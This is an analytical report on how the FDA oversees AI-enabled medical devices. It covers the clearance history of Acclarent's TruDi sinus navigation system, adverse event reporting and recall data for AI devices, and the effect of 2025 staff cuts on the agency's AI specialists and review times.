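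Two other details suggest that the FDA cleared no new version of the system between 2020 and 2023. The company chose version 2 as the predicate for version 3, and the FDA expects makers to compare a changed device with the most recently cleared version. The recall record lists software version 2.3.1 under the 2020 clearance, which was for version 2.0, so the company seems to have released at least one later update under that clearance, as the rules allow for many changes. None of the records identifies the update that introduced TruSeg and TruPath.

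This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the FDA never saw the features. The public summaries are incomplete, so the full application for version 2 could have described a labeling function that was still in development. The company might also have obtained a separate clearance for the software under another name. Or it may have decided that the features needed no new 510(k) and recorded that decision in a letter to file, but there is no direct evidence that such a letter exists.

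If the company did make that decision, it would be hard to defend. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance, a change meant to reduce a known risk probably needs a new 510(k). Acclarent's announcement includes a warning that inaccurate navigation can injure the eye sockets or the central nervous system, and TruSeg alerts surgeons when an instrument approaches the eyes or the brain. Acclarent also quoted a surgeon, a paid consultant to the company, who said the technology could help surgeons "avoid unintended consequences".

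An alert near the brain has little purpose except to prevent injury, so the company would not be very convincing if it replied that TruSeg was mainly a planning aid and that neither the tracking nor the intended use had changed. In 2023 the FDA cleared improvements to the same functions in only 28 days, which the company could also cite, but this shows only that the FDA accepted version 3. It is not clear whether reviewers looked at the model behind the labels.

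TruDi is also missing from the version of the FDA's list of AI devices that covers decisions through September 2025. Neither Acclarent nor any of the three clearance numbers appears there. The list does include Brainlab's ENT EM, a competing product with the same product code as TruDi, which the FDA cleared in April 2023. It also includes heart-mapping software from Biosense Webster.

TruDi's absence from the FDA's list of AI devices is weak evidence of what the agency's reviewers knew, because TruDi's summaries contain none of the AI-related terms that the agency searches for. But the absence affects research based on the list. Lunde's search for patient trials of 1,357 AI devices would not have covered TruDi, and anyone who counts incidents involving listed devices will miss the reports about it.

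## How the FDA learns of problems after a device is sold

Once a device is on sale, the FDA learns of its faults mainly through reports from manufacturers and hospitals, a process it calls post-market surveillance. For TruDi's AI features, this surveillance may have been the FDA's first chance to notice a problem, because no public record shows that reviewers saw the features before surgeons used them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reporting system grew out of one for hardware such as stents and artificial hips. The system works best when a device visibly fails and harms a patient.

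### Who has to report

21 CFR Part 803, a regulation the FDA published in December 1995, sets out the reporting duties of manufacturers, importers and "user facilities". User facilities include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient surgery centers, but not doctors' offices.

| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | The FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
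| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | The FDA and the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunctions of the same kind | The manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Deaths | The FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| User facility | Serious injuries | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Doctors and patients | Nothing, but they may report voluntarily | The FDA or the manufacturer | None |

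A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent such damage. The deadline runs from the day the company or hospital learns of the event. The rule covers any event to which a device may have contributed, even through a user's mistake or a confusing label, so an adverse event report does not establish what caused the event.

Suppose a navigation system shows the tip of an instrument a centimeter away from its real position. The surgeon notices, switches the system off and finishes the operation safely. The hospital doesn't have to report this, because hospitals must report only deaths and serious injuries. If the surgeon complains to the manufacturer, the company must judge whether the same fault would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. If so, it has 30 days to tell the FDA. The FDA will probably never learn of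 the fault if the surgeon doesn't complain.

So the manufacturer makes the main judgment here, as it does when it decides whether a software change needs a new 510(k). Some manufacturers do not report what they should. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes a warming blanket that had burned patients. The company had not reported the burns, and the FDA found out when an inspector visited the factory in 2023. ProPublica reported a larger case, in which Philips Respironics did not notify the FDA of thousands of complaints it received about its breathing machines before it recalled them. Neither case involved AI, but the makers of AI devices work under the same rules.

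### What the FDA can do with a report

FDA officials told GAO that they receive and review 2 to 4 million adverse event reports a year. Three million reports a year would be about 12,000 every working day, so staff can presumably investigate only a small share in depth. The agency posts redacted versions of the reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

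If a report looks worrying, the FDA can ask the manufacturer for more information, inspect its factory, or warn doctors directly. Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can order the maker of a Class II or Class III device to study how the device performs in use, for example when a failure would be reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

The agency can also seek a recall, in which the maker removes a device from use or corrects it. A software update can count as a correction, as it did when Acclarent fixed the display of TruDi's curette. A company that removes or corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within 10 working days. The FDA then places the recall in one of three classes, with Class I for the most dangerous faults.

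Companies start nearly all recalls themselves. GAO counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The manufacturer identified the problem in 3,788 of these, or 96%, and the FDA in 145. In the remaining case, the company acted on a formal request from the agency.

The FDA ordered no recalls in those five years. It has had the power to order them since 1990 but has used it only four times, most recently in 1992. To order one, it must find a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm. It must then tell the company to stop distributing the device and to warn users, and offer the company a hearing, before it can require a recall.

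This record does not necessarily show weakness, because a company that expects an order has good reason to act first. But the power is too cumbersome for disputes about how to carry out a recall that a company has already begun. FDA officials described cases in which they wanted a company to alert the public, or to contact patients as well as doctors, and the company disagreed. The agency can then give advice or publish its own warning, but it cannot make the company change its plan.

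### Why the system suits AI poorly

Each adverse event report describes what happened to one patient, but many kinds of AI failure are hard to see in a single patient.

If a program fails to mark a nodule on a chest scan and the radiologist misses it too, nobody has a reason to file a report. The patient may learn of the cancer two years later, when few people would think to check what the software had shown. Babic and colleagues describe a 2019 case in which a test for heart disease, the HeartFlow Analysis, wrongly gave a patient a negative result. Doctors discovered the mistake because the patient later developed serious chest pain and had another scan. The company traced the error to a human analyst rather than the software, but a software error could have stayed hidden in the same way.

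Some outputs cannot be right or wrong for a single patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that reports an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. This is not clearly a malfunction, because one in five patients with a correct 80% estimate should be healthy. But if the device reports 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 of them are ill, it is badly miscalibrated. Someone has to collect all 100 results to see this, and the reporting rules don't require anyone to do so. The same problem arises when a device works well on average but poorly for one ethnic group.

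A device's performance can also change while its software stays the same. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because a hospital buys a new make of scanner or starts to treat older patients. In concept drift, the link between the inputs and the right answer changes, so the same signs point to a different outcome than before. Either can make a device less accurate over several months without any single event that a hospital would have to report.

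Even when someone files a report, it may be impossible to tell that AI was involved. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) found in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* that most regulators' databases do not tag devices as using AI. For an earlier review of adverse events, the team had to screen reports by hand because automated text analysis was not accurate enough. The international codes for device problems help little because one category covers both ordinary programs and AI systems. The FDA's separate list of AI devices is a partial remedy, but it does not include TruDi.

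MAUDE also does not record how often doctors use each device. Reuters found at least 100 reports about TruDi, but without the number of operations, nobody can calculate a rate or compare it with a competing system's. The number of reports is also unreliable. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of MAUDE reports on a different kind of device, lists under-reporting and duplicate reports among the database's limits. It also mentions "stimulated reporting", in which people send in more reports for an outside reason, such as publicity. Manufacturers of many devices may also group similar malfunctions into one summary, so a single entry can cover several events.

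Most of these weaknesses affect ordinary devices too, and MAUDE can still be useful without producing rates. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely. In both cases, the system reportedly failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Two such reports are enough to justify calling the manufacturer. MAUDE works best for faults like these that are sudden and obvious to the user, which can include a wrong instrument position on a surgeon's screen.

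### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues matched AI devices with 510(k) clearance to MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 and found 943 reports. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a glucose meter that patients use with a phone app accounted for 594 of them, or 63%. The article also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but this does not match its table, in which the four most-reported product codes make up 82%.

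The researchers warn against concluding that these two products are bad. Their makers may be more careful about reporting, and some of the glucose meter's "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as testing with an expired strip. Both deaths in the data involved the glucose meter. One patient's family made clear that the death was unrelated to the device, and nothing indicated that the device had played a part in the other death.

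Reports on AI devices were also less complete than reports on devices in general. They did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional in 73% of cases, compared with 43% for all devices. The date of the event was missing in 32%, compared with 21.9%, and the location was missing in every AI device report. An investigator who suspects that a model performs worse at certain hospitals would need this information. However, the gap may partly reflect reports on the glucose meter, because patients at home tend to give fewer details than hospitals do.

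*From model failure to system harm*, a review published in 2026, cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, of which 16% described harm and 4% near misses. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, cite a finding that over 80% of reported events with such devices came from problems in acquiring data, as when a sensor supplies faulty readings or none. If so, the AI model was seldom the reported cause. Models may rarely fail, or their failures may go unreported because people notice a missing reading far more easily than a wrong prediction.

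Most AI devices do not appear in MAUDE. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched it for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024 and found reports for 52. They also searched the safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and for 22 of these the researchers found neither a report nor a notice. The researchers may have missed some matches because a device's name differed between databases, but the result suggests that companies often find faults by means other than publicly available reports.

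### How often companies recall AI devices

The best-known study of AI recalls is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter by Lee, Kramer and colleagues published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. The study checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and linked 60 of them, or 6.3%, to 182 recalls. The manufacturer attributed 109 of these recalls to a diagnostic or measurement error. Another 44 involved a delay or loss of function.

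Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of the device's clearance, which the letter describes as "approximately double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices". The rate here is the share of recalls that came in the first year, which must therefore be about 22% for all 510(k) devices. The comparison does not mean that companies recall AI devices twice as often as other devices.

The letter's source for the general figure is *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021). The article's text doesn't give a first-year share, so Lee and colleagues may have worked it out from the graphs.

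The comparison also has two more serious problems. First, many of the AI devices were new. If the FDA cleared a device in January 2024, any recall by November 2024 had to fall within its first year. Dubin and colleagues followed every device for at least two years and some for twelve, which left much more time for late recalls. A group of young devices will therefore show a high share of early recalls even if its products are no worse. Second, the two teams counted recalls differently. Dubin and colleagues treated recalls of a device on the same date as one, while Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so one early fault in several related products could add several recalls to the AI total.

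Companies have recalled a smaller share of AI devices than of medical devices in general. Estimates for AI devices range from 4.8% (Ren and colleagues) to 6.3% (Lee and colleagues). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports 5.8% and notes that this is lower than the rate for other 510(k) devices. Dubin and colleagues found that companies had recalled 10.7% of the 28,246 devices that received 510(k) clearance from 2008 to 2017, and 16.1% of radiology devices. The radiology figure is probably the fairer comparison, since most AI devices are radiology devices. A newer study, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)*, reports 11.4% for devices outside plastic surgery that the FDA cleared from 2008 to 2023.

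These lower figures look better than they should because many AI devices are new and have had little time to run into trouble. An estimate by Lee and colleagues that accounts for time on the market implies that companies recall about 8% of AI devices within five years. The equivalent estimate by Dubin and colleagues for all 510(k) devices is 12.6% within nine years. The periods differ too much for a firm conclusion, but neither figure suggests that AI devices are especially prone to recall.

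A low recall rate is also weak evidence of safety. A company recalls a device only after someone finds a fault. Lee and colleagues also did not count software updates that the maker had not labeled as recalls, so a company that quietly retrained a poor model would not appear in their figures.

### Recalls and clinical validation

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported any clinical validation, meaning a test on data from real patients. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7) for devices with no reported validation as for those with it, after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Recalled devices without reported validation also had more recalls each, with an average of 3.4, compared with 1.9 for those tested on stored data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial.

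This is a reasonable argument for more testing, but other differences between the devices could explain some of the link. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in the raw numbers. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they also considered whether each product included hardware. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the products with hardware and 2.1% of the standalone programs.

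After Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other factors, the link with clinical evidence became much weaker. Devices with missing study information had an estimated risk 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a plausible range from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. They still concluded that missing evidence raises the likelihood of a recall, because they had decided to accept any effect with at least an 80% probability, which is a fairly low bar. A physical machine can fail in many ways unrelated to AI, so hardware may well account for part of what Lee and colleagues found.

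The letter also reports that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the AI devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead to hasty launches. Large companies may instead sell to more hospitals and therefore hear about more faults. The recall database does not record how much each device was used, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

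Good trials after clearance would show more directly whether these products help patients. Lunde and colleagues found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices they checked, and their own table lists four of the 34 as retrospective, which leaves 30 that followed patients forward. In 28 of the 34, the main measure was accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Only nine reported results for separate groups of patients, such as women or older people.

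The true number of trials is probably higher, because Lunde and colleagues found them by following links in the FDA's summary pages, and a trial registered after clearance might not appear there. But only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a linked trial, and missing links seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

### Too few staff to follow up recalls

The FDA also has trouble following up on recalls that companies begin. GAO examined this work at the request of Senators Richard Durbin and Richard Blumenthal and reported its findings in December 2025. The findings cover all types of medical devices.

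FDA officials told the auditors that the agency often lacked the staff for necessary oversight. Recall coordinators prioritized the most dangerous recalls and the early steps, in which a company announces a recall and the FDA classifies it. They often did not read companies' progress reports or visit hospitals to check that the faulty devices were gone. These checks matter for software because an old version can stay on a hospital's computer long after the manufacturer releases a corrected one.

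The officials said that the last step, termination, was on the "back burner". The FDA terminates a recall when it agrees that the company has made all reasonable efforts to fix or remove the devices. Its policy is to do this within three months of the company finishing its work. Of the recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024 that the FDA had terminated by the time of the audit, 74% took longer, even though GAO allowed 90 business days, which is more than three months. Terminating Class I recalls took an average of 263 business days, or about a year.

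Terminating a recall late does not in itself endanger patients, because the company has already declared its work complete. Device makers told GAO that the delay can still do harm by making patients wary of a device that is now safe. The skipped checks are the more serious finding, because the FDA would use them to discover that a company's declaration was wrong.

Senator Durbin's statement, reported by ProPublica, that the report detailed "the harms caused by drastic staffing cuts" is only partly right. The 74% figure concerns recalls that began before October 2024, and the officials described a shortage that already existed. GAO has listed the FDA's oversight of medical products as a high-risk government program since 2009. The device lawyers Newberger, Mullen and Walsh (2025), in *Recalls*, called the findings unsurprising.

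In late 2024 the FDA began to address its shortage of recall staff by hiring for three more posts and arranging for a fourth person on contract. A federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped it from filling the three posts, and it also lost the contract. The agency had a workforce plan for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, but officials told GAO in early 2025 that they considered it obsolete. They had not worked out how many people they needed, or with what skills, for a new plan.

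GAO made two recommendations to the Department of Health and Human Services, which replied on the FDA's behalf. The department agreed to work with the FDA to plan staffing for recalls. It said only that it would consider the other recommendation, to assess whether the FDA needs the power to make companies change their recall plans and, if so, to seek that power. FDA officials told the auditors that the agency might not be able to use new powers without more resources, although a power to require clearer recall notices could save time now spent arguing with companies.

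### Measuring how AI performs in use

None of this would help with a model that slowly becomes less accurate, because there may be nothing to report or recall. On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to detect such changes. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA clears most AI devices on evidence of that kind.

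The FDA asked which measures of performance hospitals and companies use, where they get the data, and how far performance must fall before they step in. It also asked how doctors' habits affect a device over time and whether human experts or automated systems should do the checking. It was most interested in methods already in wide use with real patients. Comments were due by 1 December 2025.

The FDA said the request was for discussion only and did not propose a policy change. In draft guidance earlier in 2025, the agency had gone a little further and said that manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. But FDA guidance does not bind companies, and a draft carries even less weight.

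Researchers have suggested stronger measures. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about any significant update to a model's training data and any substantial change in where or how hospitals use it. Lee and colleagues raise the idea of clearances that expire unless the company produces data confirming that the device works. The first proposal would give the FDA early warning of drift and cost companies less than the second, but Babic and colleagues concede that a manufacturer may not know that a hospital's patients have changed.

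If clearances expired, companies would have a strong reason to study their devices for problems after sale. But hospitals could lose useful devices when a small company cannot afford the study, and the FDA would have to review far more data than it does now.

Both proposals also depend on information that manufacturers often lack. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the software's answers with the correct diagnoses, which are in the hospital's records. For a slow-growing cancer, the correct diagnosis may take years to emerge. A company can more easily watch for changes in the inputs, such as images from an unfamiliar scanner, and in how often its software flags a problem. Such changes are useful warnings, but they may have harmless explanations, so the hospital would still have to check some cases.

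In September 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI that includes possible approaches to monitoring after sale, as TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports. Comments were due by 19 October 2026. Because the paper is about generative AI, it may do little for the monitoring of AI devices already on the FDA's list. By September 2026 Congress had also told the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor devices after sale.

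## The FDA's AI specialists: hiring from about 2021 and losses from 2025

Because the FDA learns little about how AI performs in use, it depends heavily on catching problems before a device goes on sale. Around 2021 or 2022 it began recruiting more scientists who could find such problems in AI. It lost many of them in 2025, while applications were increasing.

### What the specialists did

Reuters interviewed five current and former FDA scientists who had reviewed AI devices. One former employee said the specialists tried to "break" a device's AI model. They tested the algorithm in various clinical situations and checked whether its performance declined over time. They also tried to limit hallucinations, in which a model generates false information.

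A specialist might ask, for instance, how well a program that marks lung nodules works on patients with scarred lungs, or on images from a make of scanner that the company never tested. The specialist might also check whether software that sharpens blurred scans ever adds a spot that is not in the patient's body.

The specialists also explained the technology to the officials who made the decisions. "Some senior regulators have no idea how these technologies work," one former employee told Reuters. That may be an exaggeration, but they also described meeting with senior regulators to explain why a particular product seemed safe or unsafe.

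### Who does what at the device center

The review offices of the Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH), the FDA's device center, decide on applications. Each office covers certain fields of medicine, and the Office of Radiological Health handles most AI devices. Its reviewers can call on experts from outside the office. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, a review may involve from one expert to six or more, in subjects such as software, cybersecurity and sterility.

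Much of the AI expertise came from the Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability (DIDSR), part of CDRH's research laboratories. Three current and former employees told Reuters that the division had become the agency's key resource for assessing the safety of medical AI. It had grown to about 40 people by early 2025, even though the FDA often had to persuade computer scientists to turn down higher pay in the private sector.

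The Digital Health Center of Excellence, with a staff of around 30, worked on policy. It communicated with companies and wrote guidance, according to *Key digital and device leaders depart FDA* (Aguilar, 2025), a newsletter from the health news site STAT. MedTech Dive credits the center with guiding the FDA's AI policy while the agency drafted and completed its guidance on predetermined change control plans.

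A shortage at DIDSR could therefore weaken the review of a particular device, while a shortage at the Digital Health Center would more likely delay guidance on what companies should test.

### The cuts of 2025

The Trump administration froze federal hiring on 20 January 2025. In February it dismissed hundreds of FDA employees who were on probation, usually because they had worked there for less than two years. The dismissals were part of a cost-cutting campaign by the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led.

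Dismissing people by length of service hit the AI teams hard because the FDA had hired so many of their members recently, according to Scott Whitaker, head of the device industry group AdvaMed, in Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff*. Some of those dismissed had been there longer. Quentin Moore, a reviewer of AI and other software, had joined the imaging software team almost three years earlier, according to RAPS.

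The first counts of the losses varied widely. Radiology Business' *Imaging industry lobbying group criticizes FDA staffing cuts* cites a STAT report that the FDA was dismissing 10 of the 40 staff who reviewed imaging devices, "along with 40 on a team tied to AI research". Reuters gives 40 as the size of the whole of DIDSR, so the second figure may be the size of the team rather than the number dismissed. The New York Times counted at least 25 AI experts, according to Medical Economics.

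The FDA reversed many of the dismissals later in February. Fierce Biotech, again citing STAT, reported that the agency had rehired two of the three people dismissed from its digital health office, along with some reviewers of AI imaging software. Industry fees had funded the jobs of many of the people it asked back, according to RAPS.

A second round of cuts on 1 April removed about 200 people from CDRH. Citeline's *CDRH Staff Cuts Focus On Administrative Workers, Spare Reviewers* reported that most of them did administrative work. Many others then retired early or found new jobs.

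Reuters, citing unnamed FDA insiders, reported that DIDSR lost about 15 of its 40 scientists to layoffs and voluntary departures, and that the Digital Health Center lost about a third of its staff, or roughly ten people. These totals are compatible with the higher counts from February 2025, which included people who later returned. If the digital health office permanently lost only one person to the February dismissals, most of its losses must have come later, and many may have been resignations.

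The Digital Health Center also kept losing its leaders. Its director, Troy Tazbaz, left on 31 January 2025, before the mass dismissals, and returned to the software company Oracle. Sonja Fulmer took over as acting director and left for the Mayo Clinic that summer. Jessica Paulsen, who had worked at the FDA for 15 years, then led the center until December, when Aguilar reported that she was leaving too. The FDA made at least one senior hire in this period. Rick Abramson, a radiologist from Vanderbilt University, joined to support its work on AI, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy.

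### How many people the device center lost

In spring 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services did not answer repeated requests from MedTech Dive for the number of people working at CDRH. The center usually publishes the number in its annual report but left it out of the 2025 edition.

An appendix to the FDA's performance report gives an official count of the employees in each center who have to record their working hours. At CDRH this was everyone, 1,782 people on 30 September 2025. MedTech Dive gives the 2024 total as 2,260. If the two counts used the same definition, the center lost about 21% of its staff. This is close to the 20% fall that, according to MedTech Dive, a device industry group mentioned in its talks with the FDA.

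Federal personnel data show that the FDA as a whole shrank by a similar proportion, losing about 21% of its staff, or more than 4,400 people, between September 2024 and January 2026. The health department put the reduction at 4,550 employees as of April 2026, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Requests GAO Review FDA's Use of User Fee Funds* (2026).

These totals make the insiders' figures for the two AI units plausible but do not confirm them. DIDSR's reported loss of 15 out of 40 people, or 38%, is well above the average for the center. Outsiders would need staffing figures for each unit to check it. In February 2026 device companies asked the FDA to publish figures for each office, but CDRH offered a total for the center instead, according to MedTech Dive.

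### Workload and review times

Two former employees told Reuters that the workload of some device reviewers had nearly doubled since the cuts. The average increase was probably much smaller. Submissions of all kinds to CDRH rose from 20,727 in 2024 to 21,780 in 2025. Based on the staff totals, submissions per employee rose by about a third.

However, the workload could have nearly doubled in a unit that lost more people. If DIDSR's remaining 25 scientists had to do all the work of the original 40, and that work grew by 10%, as the number of 510(k) applications to the radiology office did in fiscal year 2025, each scientist would have about three-quarters more to do. This is an illustration, because the former employees were talking about device reviewers in general and the FDA does not publish workloads for individual staff.

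According to Mesko's yearly counts, the number of AI devices reaching the market did not fall in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Companies would have submitted many of the 2026 devices after the cuts, so the FDA was not only completing reviews it had begun before them.

*Experts* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that lawyers expected the layoffs to make the FDA miss the review goals it had agreed with the industry. In October 2025, CDRH's director, Michelle Tarver, said the center was on track to meet them (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Tarver*). The FDA did meet its main goal for 510(k)s, which is to decide 95% of them within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. By 30 June 2026, it had decided 97.9% of the applications received in fiscal year 2025 within that limit, according to its *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026).

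Total time, which includes the company's time, averaged 139 days for applications from fiscal year 2024, against a goal of 124. The goal for 2025 is 112 days, and the average so far is about 141, so the FDA and the industry will almost certainly miss it again. But the problem began before the cuts, because most of the 2024 applications had received a decision by February 2025.

The radiology office's figures are the most useful for AI, since Lee and Youn's numbers imply that AI devices make up nearly half of the office's clearances.

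| 510(k)s at the Office of Radiological Health, by fiscal year received | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 488 | 461 | 506 |
| Average days with the FDA | 71.5 | 74.8 | 77.9 |
| Average days with the company | 63.5 | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| Average total days | 135.0 | 141.9 | 149.8 |
| Average review cycles | 1.72 | 1.76 | 1.82 |
| Rejected as not substantially equivalent | 7 | 11 | 5 |

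Every decision in the table came within the 90-day limit, although one application from 2025 was still pending past its deadline. Reviews became slower each year, while the average for the whole device center barely changed. Quick reviews also became less common. The fastest fifth of radiology decisions took up to 52 days of FDA time in 2023 and up to 72 in 2025. The office seems to have had less time to spare, but about half of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, so the 2025 cuts cannot explain all of it.

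The cardiovascular office, which handles the second-largest group of AI devices, shows clearer signs of strain. It met the 90-day limit for 95.7% of its applications from 2024 and 93.3% of those from 2025. The 2025 figure did not count as a miss because the 95% goal applies to the center as a whole.

### How scrutiny could fall while output holds

The review goals measure how quickly the FDA makes decisions, not whether a reviewer noticed that a company had tested its software on too few older patients. A busy reviewer can meet the deadline by asking fewer questions, and has some incentive to do so. GAO found that meeting the time goals was an explicit factor in how the FDA rated many device reviewers, according to Citeline's *FDA Employee Assessments Don’t Always Include User Fee Performance Goals*.

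The loss of specialists is especially hard to see in these figures. A review can go ahead without advice from DIDSR, and may finish sooner if nobody raises a difficult question about the training data. "If you don't have the resources, things are more likely to be missed," a former reviewer told Reuters.

CDRH may also have protected its reviews by giving up other work. According to MedTech Dive, it told companies in October 2025 that staff had been "focused solely on review work" for most of the year, and that this had caused "some system strain". It published fewer policy documents in 2025, and GAO had already found that it lacked the staff to follow up recalls properly.

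The FDA's records of working time support this explanation. In fiscal year 2025, CDRH's laboratories, which include DIDSR, contributed the equivalent of 52 full-time employees to the program that industry fees support, mainly the review of applications, up from 37 the year before. The scientists who remained may have spent more time on reviews and less on research. If so, applicants did not immediately lose access to expert advice, but the FDA may have done less of the research that helps it test new kinds of AI. DIDSR's contribution could still have fallen, because these figures cover all the laboratories and the fiscal year began four months before the first dismissals.

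Other official figures give no sign of hasty reviews. FDA staff spent an average of 104 hours on each 510(k) in fiscal year 2025, down from 106 the year before. For De Novo requests, which involve new types of device, the average rose from 592 hours to 717. The number of review cycles in radiology increased slightly, which suggests reviewers were still sending applications back with questions. But these averages cover devices with and without AI, and an hour of review by a generalist may accomplish less than an hour by someone who knows how neural networks fail.

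Lawyers who deal with the FDA for companies have noticed changes in the quality of its feedback. Philip Desjardins of Arnold & Porter told MedTech Dive that some letters listing the problems with a 510(k) had become less detailed, so companies did not know how to respond. This could explain an increase in review cycles, since a company that misunderstands a question may have to answer it twice. Another lawyer, Jason Brooke, said that a client had received advice on how to analyze an AI product's performance, but that the FDA changed its expectations a year later.

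Losing experts could also make reviews too cautious. Whitaker warned in February 2025 that non-experts reviewing AI would make slower and "potentially inappropriately conservative decisions". Son Nguyen, a lawyer and former FDA employee, told MedTech Dive that new reviewers had taken over some clients' applications partway through and been more cautious than their predecessors. Both work for companies that want faster clearances, so they are more likely to complain about unnecessary questions than about missing ones. Even so, their accounts suggest that losing experts can make reviews less consistent, and not always more lenient.

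Andrew Nixon, the health department's spokesperson, has said that AI devices face the same standards as other products, but this does not show how well the remaining reviewers can apply them.

The FDA could settle much of this with records it probably already has. It could publish how often AI specialists took part in reviews of AI devices before and after February 2025, and for how many hours. It already audits a sample of its letters to applicants, and found that it had stated its basis for raising 87% of the problems listed in fiscal year 2024. A separate audit of letters about AI devices would show whether Desjardins's experience is typical.

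A better test would give independent experts a random sample of AI device applications from 2024 and 2026, without the dates or the FDA's decisions, and compare the weaknesses they find with those the FDA found.

### Hiring since the cuts

Nixon also told Reuters that the FDA was continuing to recruit people with expertise in AI and digital health. According to its performance report, the agency made 79 hires under the user-fee agreement in 2025, 78 of them at CDRH. It attributed the shortfall from its goal of 83 to the hiring freeze. But the FDA counts an existing employee who moves to a new post as a hire, so the number of newcomers may have been smaller.

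In spring 2026 Nixon told MedTech Dive that the FDA was hiring "more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators". On 25 March the federal jobs website listed 13 FDA vacancies, although one advertisement can cover several posts. By May the agency had hired 350 of the 3,200 additional reviewers and investigators it wanted, according to Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That is about one hire for every 13 employees the FDA had lost. The figure does not show how many of the 350 work on devices or know about AI.

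Sean Boyd, who ran CDRH's Office of Regulatory Programs until April 2025, told MedTech Dive that training a new reviewer takes two to three years. Someone who joined in May 2026 would therefore finish training in 2028 or 2029.

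## The Reuters investigation of February 2026

Reuters published its investigation a year after the FDA began dismissing AI specialists. The article contained accounts from current and former FDA staff, a count of adverse event reports on AI devices, and allegations by two patients who had strokes after sinus surgery with TruDi.

### How Reuters counted the reports

The reporters reviewed safety and legal records and interviewed doctors, nurses, scientists and regulators, including the five current and former FDA scientists who described the staff losses. Reuters matched adverse event reports to the 1,357 products on the FDA's list of AI devices and found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of these, or about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming.

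The 8% is a poor estimate of how often AI was at fault. Ordinary software can freeze or lose data, so some of the 115 reports may have nothing to do with a trained model. But a nurse may also report that a monitor missed an irregular heartbeat without mentioning the algorithm that caused the miss. Many products on the list are large machines, such as scanners, that use AI for only one task, and a report about a broken cable on such a machine would still count toward the 1,401. The article does not include the search terms or the report numbers, so other researchers cannot easily check how Reuters sorted the reports.

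The TruDi reports are probably not part of this total, because the FDA's list omits the system. Reuters gives separate figures for them.

### Eight reports before the AI launch and at least 100 after it

Before Acclarent added AI to TruDi, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury. Afterward, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two more patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. All of these reports are unconfirmed.

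The FDA first cleared the system in March 2018, about three and a half years before the AI launch, so the eight early reports amount to roughly two a year. The later reports came in over about four years, at roughly 24 a year. At the old pace, the FDA would have received about nine reports in the later period. The increase is much too large to be chance, but the counts do not show what caused it.

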